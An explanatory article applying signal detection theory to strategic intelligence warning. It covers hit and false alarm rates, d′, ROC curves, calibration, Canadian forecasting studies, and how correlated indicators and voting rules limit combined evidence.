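# Signal detection theory as a framework for strategic warning

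## What a warning system decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people, instruments and organisations use uncertain evidence to decide whether something is there. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, first for radar and radio receivers and then for human observers. Medicine later used it to measure how well radiologists read images. The theory's central claim is that any detector's record depends on both how well the evidence separates the real thing from background noise and how much evidence the detector requires before it raises an alarm. Either can cause a poor record. Weak evidence calls for better sensors or analysis, while a commander can move a badly placed alarm threshold with an order.

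Intelligence agencies face the same kind of decision when they watch for invasions, coups or new weapons and must choose when to warn their country's leaders. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, proposed that the agencies use the theory to track their performance. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, had earlier reported that neither CIA analysts nor their critics kept a tally of successful strategic warnings.

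### Strategic and tactical warning

The classic textbook on the subject is Grabo (2002), *Anticipating Surprise*, the shortened public version of a manual that Cynthia Grabo, a career warning analyst for the US government, wrote in the early 1970s. Grabo complained that "strategic warning" had "no single, accepted definition". She used the term for the earliest warning the system can give, a judgment that an adversary will probably use force at some point, whether or not an attack is imminent. That judgment can come weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning is what a front-line commander gets from radar or other sensors once the attacking force is moving. The distinction blurs in practice, and Grabo asked whether a warning in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical.

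Davis instead distinguished tactical from strategic warning by what each is about. Tactical warning concerns when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, and it has to reach officials in time for them to reconsider how ready the country is. On this definition, a government can be surprised by an incident and still have had good strategic warning. Davis cites a 1996 working group on intelligence reform that wanted to judge warning by asking "were we at an appropriate level of readiness".

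Two decades later, Proctor (2024) reviewed the literature and consulted practitioners for *The Warning Renaissance*, and still found surprisingly little agreement inside the US intelligence community about what warning is. Some writers separate strategic from tactical warning by lead time, others by the rank of the person who receives it or by the kind of threat. Proctor would drop both terms. Even so, strategic warning can still be understood as notice of a major threat or change, given early enough for leaders to alter policy or preparations.

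One part of the disagreement does affect the scoring, because counting successes requires first deciding whose warning counts. Grabo reports that analysts who followed her method correctly forecast North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, while Davis lists the same attack among the major failures to warn. Both can be right, and a newcomer to the business unintentionally explained why when he heard about the forecast: "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you." The 1950 warning was a success if the detector is the analyst, but a failure if the detector is the whole chain that ends with a president who acts.

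### Graded evidence, yes-or-no alarm

In the first half of 1990, American analysts had to judge whether Iraq would invade Kuwait. Grabo calls a step that analysts would expect an adversary to take before a war, such as calling up reservists, an *indicator*, and information that the step is actually under way an *indication*. Indications accumulate, contradict one another and sometimes turn out to be wrong, so the case for an invasion is stronger at some times than at others. But analysts either tell the president to prepare for an invasion or they don't, so somebody has to choose how strong the evidence must be before they do. In signal detection theory, this threshold is the *criterion*.

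Four outcomes are then possible. If the analysts raise the alarm, the result is a hit if Iraq invades and a false alarm if it doesn't. If they stay quiet, the result is a miss if Iraq invades and a correct silence if it doesn't. The actual result was a miss. According to Davis, analysts had judged repeatedly over the preceding year that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. They assumed that it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran, an assumption so widely shared that they rarely examined it.

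Real warnings often allow more than a yes or no. Grabo allowed for judgments that were "positive, negative or qualified", and Proctor describes a US Defense Department system with four watch conditions, running from an environment in which a crisis could arise to a crisis that is imminent. Each step up the scale has its own criterion, so each can still be scored as a yes-or-no alarm. It is a worse mistake to treat the evidence itself as coming in two kinds. American practice has traditionally sorted warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous", and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple 2024) argues that this split gives policymakers a false sense of security and can lead to disaster when they wait for certainty.

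The theory applies whether the question concerns the present (does this country have the materials for a weapon?) or the future (will this dictator fall next month?). McClelland requires only that the truth comes out eventually. Grabo thought a warning was a hypothesis that nobody could confirm or refute "until it is too late". That is a serious problem for the person who has to act on the warning, but it doesn't prevent anyone from scoring it afterwards.

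Both kinds of error can be deadly, as McClelland shows by comparing two cases of tactical warning. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet, judged it not to be hostile and sent it a routine warning. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suspects that the *Stark*'s miss made American commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. That is a reasonable guess, because people in experiments do move their criterion when the consequences of one error get worse, but two incidents cannot establish it.

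### Hit rate, false alarm rate, false alarm ratio

Suppose an analyst, A, reviews 500 tense borders over a career and for each one either warns of an invasion within six months or stays quiet. Invasions follow in 20 of the 500 cases. The numbers here are invented.

| | Invasion | No invasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 hits | 48 false alarms | 64 |
| Silence | 4 misses | 432 correct silences | 436 |
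| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real events for which the system raised an alarm (16 of 20, or 80%). Meteorologists call it the probability of detection. The *false alarm rate* is the share of quiet cases in which the system raised an alarm (48 of 480, or 10%). The *false alarm ratio* is the share of alarms that were false (48 of 64, or 75%).

The last two have similar names and the same numerator, 48 false alarms, but very different denominators. A critic can correctly say that three in four of A's warnings were wrong, and A can correctly reply that nine in ten quiet borders drew no warning. The two measures differ so much because quiet borders outnumber invasions by 24 to 1, so even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

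A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. Someone who raises the alarm every time has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%. Someone who raises it at random, however often, will in the long run have equal hit and false alarm rates. As McClelland puts it, a detector beats guessing to the extent that its hit rate exceeds its false alarm rate.

### Two analysts with the same evidence

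Suppose a second analyst, B, reviews the same 500 borders and reads the evidence exactly as A does, giving every border the same score for the likelihood of invasion on a scale from 0 to 100. They differ only in their thresholds: A warns at 50 and B at 70. B therefore warns less often, with 11 hits, 9 misses, 12 false alarms and 468 correct silences.

Neither A nor B is better, because they extract exactly the same information from the evidence. Their ranking depends on the measure used. An inquiry that counted misses would prefer A, who had four to B's nine. If an auditor calculated the percentage of correct calls instead, B would rank higher, with 479 of 500 cases right (95.8%) against A's 448 (89.6%). B's record would become the same as A's if B started to warn at 50.

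Both measures also give high scores to analysts who do no analysis. An analyst who always warns never misses an invasion, and because invasions are rare, one who never warns is right 96% of the time, more often than A or B. McClelland rejects percentage correct because it depends on how common the event is as well as on the detector.

The same measures can hide a real difference in skill. An analyst C with A's 16 hits and B's 12 false alarms would be better than both, catching as many invasions as A with a quarter of the false alarms. Yet C and A would have the same number of misses, and C's 96.8% correct would be less than a percentage point above the score for never warning. Separating skill from readiness to raise an alarm requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Measures such as d′ (the distance between the average evidence in real cases and in quiet ones, in standard deviations)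 combine the two.

Actual warning records are much less complete than these tables. Dramatic failures always attract attention, while successes, as Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence*, may pass unnoticed even inside the government. Correct decisions not to warn leave hardly any trace, and McClelland points out that agencies get no credit for them. The record therefore consists mainly of misses and a few notorious false alarms. Davis describes the result for analysts, who are blamed for failure to warn if they are too cautious and for "crying wolf" if they are too aggressive. Without a count of the correct decisions not to warn, no one can calculate the false alarm rate, so no one can tell which of the two complaints is fair.

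### From radar to Pearl Harbor

The practical problem arose in the Second World War, when radar operators had to decide whether a mark on a screen was an aircraft. Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* traces the mathematics to statistical decision theory, which communication engineers applied in the early 1940s to messages on noisy channels. The theory took shape in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out there how an ideal detector would behave, and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. In 1954 Tanner and the psychologist John Swets published "A decision-making theory of visual detection", with funding from the US Army Signal Corps. David Green and Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* in 1966.

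The theory's picture of the observer was new to psychology. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* describes the observer as an active decision-maker, not a passive receiver. A listener who says "no" to a faint tone may have heard something but wanted more evidence before saying "yes", so the answer depends on the listener's criterion as well as their hearing.

Between those two publications, the vocabulary reached strategic warning separately, through *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. The book, which has chapters called "Signals for Honolulu" and "Noise in Honolulu", examines the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, which killed more than 2,400 Americans according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. As *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) describes her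 explanation, the United States had the relevant information but lost it in "a plethora of irrelevant" material, spread among separate military services. Messages that look unmistakable in hindsight were ambiguous in December 1941, and some did not fit an air attack on Hawaii. Plenty of evidence supported the wrong readings. Intelligence officers still call this difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem".

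Wohlstetter borrowed the words "signal" and "noise" but not the mathematics. Her signals are individual messages that pointed to the attack, and her noise is the mass of other messages around them. In signal detection theory, a signal is a whole case in which an attack is coming, and noise is a whole case in which none is, however alarming the messages. A history of a single attack contains no noise cases in this sense, so it cannot yield a false alarm rate.

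Mathematical models of the single case came much later. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled an analyst who revises the probabilities of several scenarios as signals arrive and must choose between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. In their reconstruction of Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, but the Americans misinterpreted it.

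Other explanations of Pearl Harbor put less weight on the clutter. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, a declassified CIA article, stresses national stereotypes and wishful thinking, which can lead an officer to discount a clear message. The evidence may have been too faint, or the officers who read it may have demanded too much before they would sound an alarm. Either failing would produce a miss, so Pearl Harbor alone cannot show which one occurred. To choose between them, a historian would also need to examine hits, false alarms and correct rejections, beginning with the weeks when similar messages came in and no attack followed.

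## How well evidence separates a real threat from noise

Invented analyst A has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while invented analyst B has rates of 55% and 2.5%. A fair measure of skill should rate them equally. Signal detection theory derives such a measure from a simple model of how their scores for the borders arise.

### Two overlapping curves

Most of the 480 quiet borders have low scores, but a few look alarming because a neighbour is holding an exercise or an agent has passed on a false rumour. The standard version of the theory assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that scores for the 20 borders where an invasion is coming follow another, equally wide but centred on a higher score. The curves overlap because some invaders hide their preparations well and some peaceful neighbours behave suspiciously.

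The units are arbitrary, so we can set the average for quiet borders at zero and measure in standard deviations (about two-thirds of the cases in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of its average). The average for invasions is then d′, the sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the evidence can't distinguish an invasion from a quiet border. If d′ is 4, the curves barely overlap.

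The criterion is a vertical line through both curves, and the analyst warns about every border to the right of it. The false alarm rate is the share of the noise curve to the right of the line, and the hit rate is the share of the signal curve to the right of it. Moving the line left raises both rates and moving it right lowers them, but the distance between the curves stays the same.

### Recovering d′ from two rates

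Nobody can see the curves. But a record supplies two rates, and two are enough. Let *k* be the position of the criterion and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The false alarm rate is then Φ(−*k*) and the hit rate is Φ(d′ − *k*). The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(false alarm rate) is −*k* and z(hit rate) is d′ − *k*. Subtract one from the other and *k* drops out:

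d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12. For B, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.025) is −1.96, which gives 2.09. The small difference between A and B comes from using whole numbers of invasions. Analyst C, with A's hit rate and B's false-alarm rate, has a d′ of 2.80. From the false-alarm rates, we can also tell that A warns when the evidence is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for a quiet border, while B waits until it is 1.96 above.

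The formula gives no finite d′ for an analyst who catches all 20 invasions, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to subtract half a case and enter 19.5 out of 20. A worse problem, which no correction fixes, is that small samples make d′ imprecise. A's score of 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so A's d′ might be as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.7, even if the false alarm rate were known exactly. A service that sees one invasion a decade will never have enough cases to measure its d′ for invasions precisely.

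### The ROC curve and the area under it

Now keep d′ at 2.1 and slide the criterion along. Each position yields one pair of rates:

| Criterion (standard deviations above the average noise case) | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1.96 (B) | 2.5% | 56% |
| 1.28 (A) | 10% | 79% |
| 0 | 50% | 98% |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radio engineering) shows how the hit rate, on the vertical axis, and the false alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, change as the analyst lowers the threshold for warning. It starts in the lower left corner, where the analyst never warns, and ends in the upper right, where the analyst always warns. It climbs steeply at first, because very strong evidence is much more common in signal cases than in noise cases, then flattens out. Guessing produces a straight diagonal between those corners. The larger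 d′ is, the further the curve bows towards the upper left corner, where the analyst warns of every invasion and raises no false alarms. A and B are two points on one curve, and C is on a higher one. Which point on the curve to use depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, condenses the whole curve into one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It has a plain meaning too. Pick one signal case and one noise case at random: the AUC is the chance that the signal case has the stronger evidence, with ties counting as half. Under the bell-curve model the AUC follows directly from d′. The difference between the two randomly chosen scores is itself normally distributed, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

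AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 1 therefore gives an AUC of about 0.76, a d′ of 1.5 gives 0.86, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. For A and B, d′ is 2.1 and the AUC is 0.93.

### When the curves have other shapes

The analysis so far assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Equal width is doubtful for strategic warning. Some invasions follow months of open mobilisation and others come with almost no warning, so scores for real threats may well vary more than scores for quiet borders.

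If the signal and noise curves differ in width, d′ depends on the criterion. Suppose the average invasion lies 2 noise standard deviations above the average quiet border, and the signal curve is one and a half times as wide as the noise curve. An analyst with a criterion of 0 would get a d′ of 1.33 from the formula. With a criterion of 2.5, the same analyst reading the same evidence would get 2.17. The more cautious record would look much more skilful although only the threshold had changed, and d′ was meant to prevent that confusion. Detecting the problem requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, each from a different threshold.

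If analysts attach probabilities to their judgments, a scorer can draw the ROC curve from their record. The scorer treats 10% as the alarm threshold, then 25%, then 40% and so on, and calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate each time. Measuring the area under that curve does not require assuming normal distributions, because the area depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases.

AUC has its own weakness, because it averages the hit rate over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and a government that can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of quiet cases has no use for most of that range. Two invented detectors, both with an AUC of 0.92, show how much this can matter. The first has signal and noise curves of equal width and a d′ of 2. The second has a signal curve twice as wide as its noise curve, centred 3.16 of the noise curve's standard deviations above it. At a false alarm rate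 of 1%, the first catches 37% of real events and the second 66%. At a false alarm rate of 40%, the first does better, catching 96% to the second's 93%. Anyone choosing between them for a job that tolerates few false alarms should ignore the AUC and compare hit rates at the highest false alarm rate they can tolerate.

The part of the curve with few false alarms is the hardest to measure. Suppose that in 2% of quiet cases a neighbour holds an exercise that looks exactly like preparation for war. Any criterion loose enough to catch an openly prepared invasion will then have a false alarm rate of at least 2%, even if a bell curve fitted to the ordinary cases predicts a lower one. Measuring a rate this low takes a record of hundreds or thousands of quiet cases.

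### What the Canadian forecasts showed

Records like that are scarce, but one government unit kept a good one. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. They worked in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Privy Council Office and senior officials across the government. Alan Barnes, who ran their division, had required them to record a numerical probability for each verbal judgment, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

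Across 1,514 forecasts, the AUC was 0.940. This means that, given one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time. Under the equal-variance model, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% was also 94%, but this is a separate measure.

Senior analysts, generally those with more than four years in the unit, had an AUC of 0.951, against 0.909 for juniors. The AUC was 0.966 for questions that experts rated easier and 0.913 for harder ones. Neither the importance of the question nor its time frame made a detectable difference. Questions weren't assigned to analysts at random, so part of the seniors' advantage may come from what they worked on. Only 15 people wrote all the forecasts, many presumably about the same few crises, so the standard error of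 0.007 is probably too small.

These numbers are impressive, but they could be misleading if the scoring left out the failures. Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the reports, about 16% had no number attached because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might". In about a fifth of the rest, the outcome was too ambiguous to code. Mandel and Barnes tested how these omissions affected the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The original score was 0.074. It rose to 0.090 when ambiguous outcomes got partial credit and to 0.097 when every "could" was treated as 50%, both of which are still good. But the scores also omit conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which made up 15% of all the judgments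 and are a common form of warning.

Skill at these forecasts may not mean skill at warning of surprises. The published variance of the outcomes, 0.240, implies that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, compared with 4% for invasions in the invented border example. The base rate alone doesn't inflate an AUC, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate are each calculated within their own column of the table. The problem is the mix of questions. Many forecasts concerned ordinary politics, and some "events" were continuations of the status quo, such as a president not being elected or an alliance not forming.

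A mixture like this can produce a high AUC even when an analyst has no ability to foresee surprises. Suppose an analyst is asked 100 questions about whether a war will start, of which 5 turn out to be yes, and 100 about whether a ruler will stay in power, of which 95 turn out to be yes. If the analyst gives every war a 5% chance and every ruler a 95% chance, the AUC is 0.95, slightly above the Canadians', even though the forecasts do not distinguish one war scare from another. Nothing suggests that the Canadian analysts worked this way. Still, their pooled AUC of 0.94 does not measure how well they would separate the one war scare in twenty that ends in war from the nineteen that don't, which is what matters for strategic warning.

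Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, raised a related objection, that many of the questions in the Canadian set may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts had near-perfect scores, and 96% looked ahead less than a year. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts had found them overconfident and much less accurate, but many of those forecasts looked ahead five years or more. The experts who rated the difficulty of the Canadian questions did so afterwards, when hindsight makes most outcomes look obvious, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what the "harder" questions were being compared with.

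Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether easy questions explained the good discrimination in a larger Canadian follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They examined 3,622 forecasts, this time translating the verbal probabilities into numbers themselves, but 1,609 (44%) used language too imprecise to score. Discrimination was again very good among the rest. If easy questions were the explanation, the near-certain forecasts (5% or less, 95% or more) should have separated events from non-events best, but they did worse than the less certain ones. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the others. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though neither test measures discrimination among forecasts about war alone.

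### Being right about how sure to be

An analyst who ranks cases well by likelihood can still assign them the wrong probabilities. The measures d′ and AUC capture *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happen.

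Discrimination and calibration can each exist without the other. An analyst who gives each of the 500 borders a 4% chance of invasion is perfectly calibrated, since 4% of them are invaded, but has an AUC of 0.5. An analyst who gives 60% to every border where an invasion is coming and 55% to every quiet one has a perfect AUC but very poor calibration. The Brier score combines the two. For the Canadian forecasts it is 0.074, which is 0.240 for the variability of the outcomes, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration.

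The analysts' limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The bias was stronger on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. This is unusual, because people generally become overconfident when questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes attribute the underconfidence to caution, since analysts must defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials.

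Underconfidence is easy to correct after the fact. Mandel and Barnes pushed each probability *f* towards the nearer extreme with the formula *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and found that *a* = 2.2 worked best, which turns 75% into 92%. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The analysts had known more than their stated probabilities reflected, so this improvement needed no new intelligence. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot change the AUC.

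Mandel and Barnes caution against applying the same correction elsewhere. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When these officials thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Making their answers more extreme would make them less accurate, but two minutes of training noticeably improved their performance. The two groups may differ because Friedman's officials were answering a survey, while the Canadian analysts were writing reports that their managers reviewed.

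Readers can also misunderstand good probability estimates. The finished Canadian reports expressed probabilities in words and left out the numbers. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of about a decade of this research, found that accuracy suffers substantially if readers supply their own interpretations of terms such as "likely". If the warning system includes the policymaker, this reduces the system's sensitivity even when the analyst's own d′ is excellent.

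### Keeping score

McClelland wanted agencies to calculate measures such as d′ and AUC routinely, for individual analysts or, more likely, for teams, and to use them to find out which analytic methods work. This would add little to an analyst's workload, because the analyst would state a probability or a category and researchers would later check the outcome and calculate the measures. The agencies had adopted some techniques without adequately evaluating them, including the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst tests each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. McClelland compared the use of these techniques to tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on a great many children before clinical trials began in 1962.

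The language of the reports was an early obstacle. Recent National Intelligence Estimates, the US agencies' formal joint assessments, opened with a page defining terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly". McClelland searched the unclassified ones and found that those terms hardly appeared in the judgments themselves. "Could" was much more common, and no outcome can disprove a claim that something could happen.

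Two precedents suggested that scorekeeping helps by itself. After a year of giving probabilities, Dutch weather forecasters learned that they were forecasting events too often, and by the end of the second year their accuracy had markedly improved. American hospitals that shared infection rates confidentially through a national system cut bloodstream infections in intensive care by 31% to 43% during the 1990s. Neither case had a control group in McClelland's account, so other improvements may explain some of the gains. Weather forecasters also find out the next day whether they were right, which few intelligence analysts do.

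The Canadian project is the closest anyone has come in public to carrying out the proposal, although it started independently. Mandel recalled in Policy Options that when he met Barnes, Barnes was already checking forecasts against events for quality control. In the United States, the main effort was a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, whose best groups achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts'. The tournament also randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork, the sort of test McClelland had asked for. Tetlock and Mellers explained that such experiments can identify changes that raise the whole ROC curve, whereas the easiest response for an agency facing criticism is to move its threshold.

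Intelligence agencies have been slower to adopt routine scoring. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, reported that many people in the intelligence community resist it and would rather have critical reviewers judge the analysis. Official US standards likewise hold analysts accountable for their process more than for their results. In 2021, Mandel and Irwin found that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy. The public forecasting platform that RAND took over from two university programmes collected 200,901 forecasts and scored 298 questions before it closed. It ranked several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public by a version of the Brier score, which measures both discrimination and calibration in a single number. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to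 Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, were still arguing that American agencies should add probabilistic forecasting to the methods their analysts already use.

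## Combining several indicators and several analysts

Governments call up reservists for exercises and floods as well as for wars, so a call-up alone is weak evidence of an invasion, with a d′ of perhaps 1. Warning staffs compensate by watching dozens of indicators and employing several analysts. Weak sources can provide strong evidence together, as long as they aren't all wrong in the same cases.

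### Adding up independent evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if the event is real divided by its probability if it is not. In an invented example, a neighbour calls up reservists before 60% of invasions and in 10% of quiet periods, and sets up field hospitals before 50% of invasions and in 5% of quiet periods. The likelihood ratios are 6 and 10. If the two steps occur independently of each other, both before invasions and in quiet periods, an analyst who sees both can multiply the ratios. Seeing both steps is then 60 times as probable before an invasion as in a quiet period.

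The absence of an indicator is also evidence. Suppose the neighbour brings its diplomats' families home before 40% of invasions and in 2% of quiet periods. If the families are still abroad, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, and the total falls from 60 to 37. A staff that records only the indications it receives will overstate the danger.

Adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, shows that the rule with the lowest average loss compares this sum with a threshold that depends on the base rate and the loss from each kind of error.

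The bell-curve model shows how much the sum gains. If an indicator reads *x* standard deviations above the average quiet case, its log likelihood ratio is d′*x* − d′²/2. This averages d′²/2 in signal cases and −d′²/2 in noise cases, with a standard deviation of d′ in both. When analysts add independent indicators, the averages add up and so do the variances (the squared standard deviations). The gap between signal and noise becomes the sum of the d′² values, and the standard deviation becomes the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives

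combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

Five independent indicators, each with a d′ of 1, have a combined d′ of 2.24, slightly higher than that of the invented analysts A and B. Doubling the combined d′ would take 20 indicators in total.

The formula assumes that each reading is weighted in proportion to its d′. Combining indicators with d′ values of 2 and 0.5 then gives 2.06, a small gain over the stronger indicator alone. Adding the two readings without weights gives 1.77, which is worse than ignoring the weak indicator.

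### What correlation takes away

All good indicators rise together when an invasion is coming, and that does no harm. The damage comes from correlated errors, as when an alarming reading on one indicator at a quiet border makes an alarming reading on another more likely. Averaging *n* equally good indicators leaves the gap between signal and noise unchanged, but the errors cancel less if they are correlated. With a correlation of ρ between every pair,

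combined d′ = d′ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

| Indicators, each with d′ = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.04 | 1.38 |
| Upper limit | none | 2.24 | 1.41 |

If each indicator has a d′ of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, going from five indicators to 20 raises the combined d′ by less than 0.1, and no number of indicators can raise it above 1.41. Even at a correlation of 0.2, no number of indicators can outperform five independent ones.

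The fraction under the square root is the effective number of independent sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965, and credits Clemen and Winkler (1986) with the point that correlated forecasts contain less information than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models vote on language-reasoning questions. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would stay below about 2.6. On two of the three question sets, the best single model beat the panel.

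Correlation between indicators can occasionally help, so warning staffs can gain from watching places where they expect nothing to happen. Suppose that army radio traffic on a tense border has a d′ of 1, and traffic on a distant, peaceful border has a d′ of 0. The two share seasonal ups and downs, which give them a correlation of 0.5. The distant traffic is useless on its own, but subtracting half of its reading from that of the tense border removes some of the shared noise and raises d′ from 1 to 1.15.

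### Indicator lists with a common cause

Grabo spent much of her career at the National Indications Center, which served the US government's Watch Committee from 1950 to 1975. Her method starts with a list of indicators that analysts compile in advance and check against incoming reports. The list helps analysts remember what is important, but it also encourages them to judge a threat by counting indications. Ten indications look twice as worrying as five, even if eight of the ten have the same origin.

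Repeated reports are the simplest case of correlated errors. If one agent tells three allied services about a troop movement and each passes the story on, the staff receives three reports whose errors are perfectly correlated, so together they provide no more evidence than one. An adversary can create the same problem deliberately by planting several matching false reports.

A shared cause is harder to notice, because the reports can all be true and come from different sources. Suppose a neighbour holds a large exercise in 5% of quiet periods, and every exercise involves a reservist call-up, field hospitals and fuel convoys. In the other quiet periods, each of the three appears 5% of the time, independently. Before an invasion, each appears independently 90% of the time. Each indicator then has a likelihood ratio of 9.2, and an analyst who multiplies the three ratios gets 787. The correct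 ratio for all three together is about 15, because when all three appear in a quiet period, an exercise is nearly always the cause.

A fourth item that every exercise also includes would add nothing. Suppose instead that an indicator unrelated to exercises, such as the evacuation of civilians from border towns, appeared before only 20% of invasions but in 2% of quiet periods, whether or not an exercise was under way. It would still multiply the ratio by ten. A good list therefore groups indicators by what else could cause them, and the staff looks next for something that the leading innocent explanation would not produce.

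### Merging yes-or-no votes

Many organisations combine conclusions instead of evidence. Each analyst or sensor either raises an alarm or does not, and someone counts the alarms. Suppose five independent indicators each have a d′ of 1 and a criterion halfway between the noise and signal averages. Each then has a hit rate of about 69% and a false alarm rate of about 31%.

| Alarm if | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
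|---|---|---|---|
| any one votes yes | 99.7% | 84% | 1.77 |
| at least two do | 97% | 49% | 1.85 |
| at least three do | 83% | 17% | 1.87 |
| at least four do | 51% | 3.4% | 1.85 |
| all five do | 16% | 0.3% | 1.77 |

Changing the required number of votes mostly moves the criterion. All five voting rules have a lower d′ than the 2.24 that analysts reach by combining the full readings from the same indicators, because a vote doesn't record how strong the evidence was. At the three-vote rule's false alarm rate, analysts using the full readings would detect 90% of invasions instead of 83%.

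In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* (1998), Sorkin, West and Robinson tested voting rules on groups of people. Each member saw a noisy display and voted yes or no on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five and seven did best under a simple majority and worse when the rule required more votes, as the theory predicted.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) uses signal detection theory to show that a different quorum often beats majority voting, because false alarms and misses are separate errors that need not be equally common. For example, if five cautious, independent analysts each have a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%, majority rule almost eliminates false alarms but lowers the hit rate to 32%. If two votes are enough to issue a warning, the group has a hit rate of 66%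 and a false alarm rate of 2.3%, both better than any single analyst's.

In the foreword to Grabo's book, James Williams, a former director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that accurate and timely warning had most often come from a minority viewpoint rather than a majority consensus. Majority rule among cautious analysts may explain this pattern. But the remark covers only warnings that came true, and a fair test would also count minority predictions of attacks that never came.

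### Weighting votes by reliability

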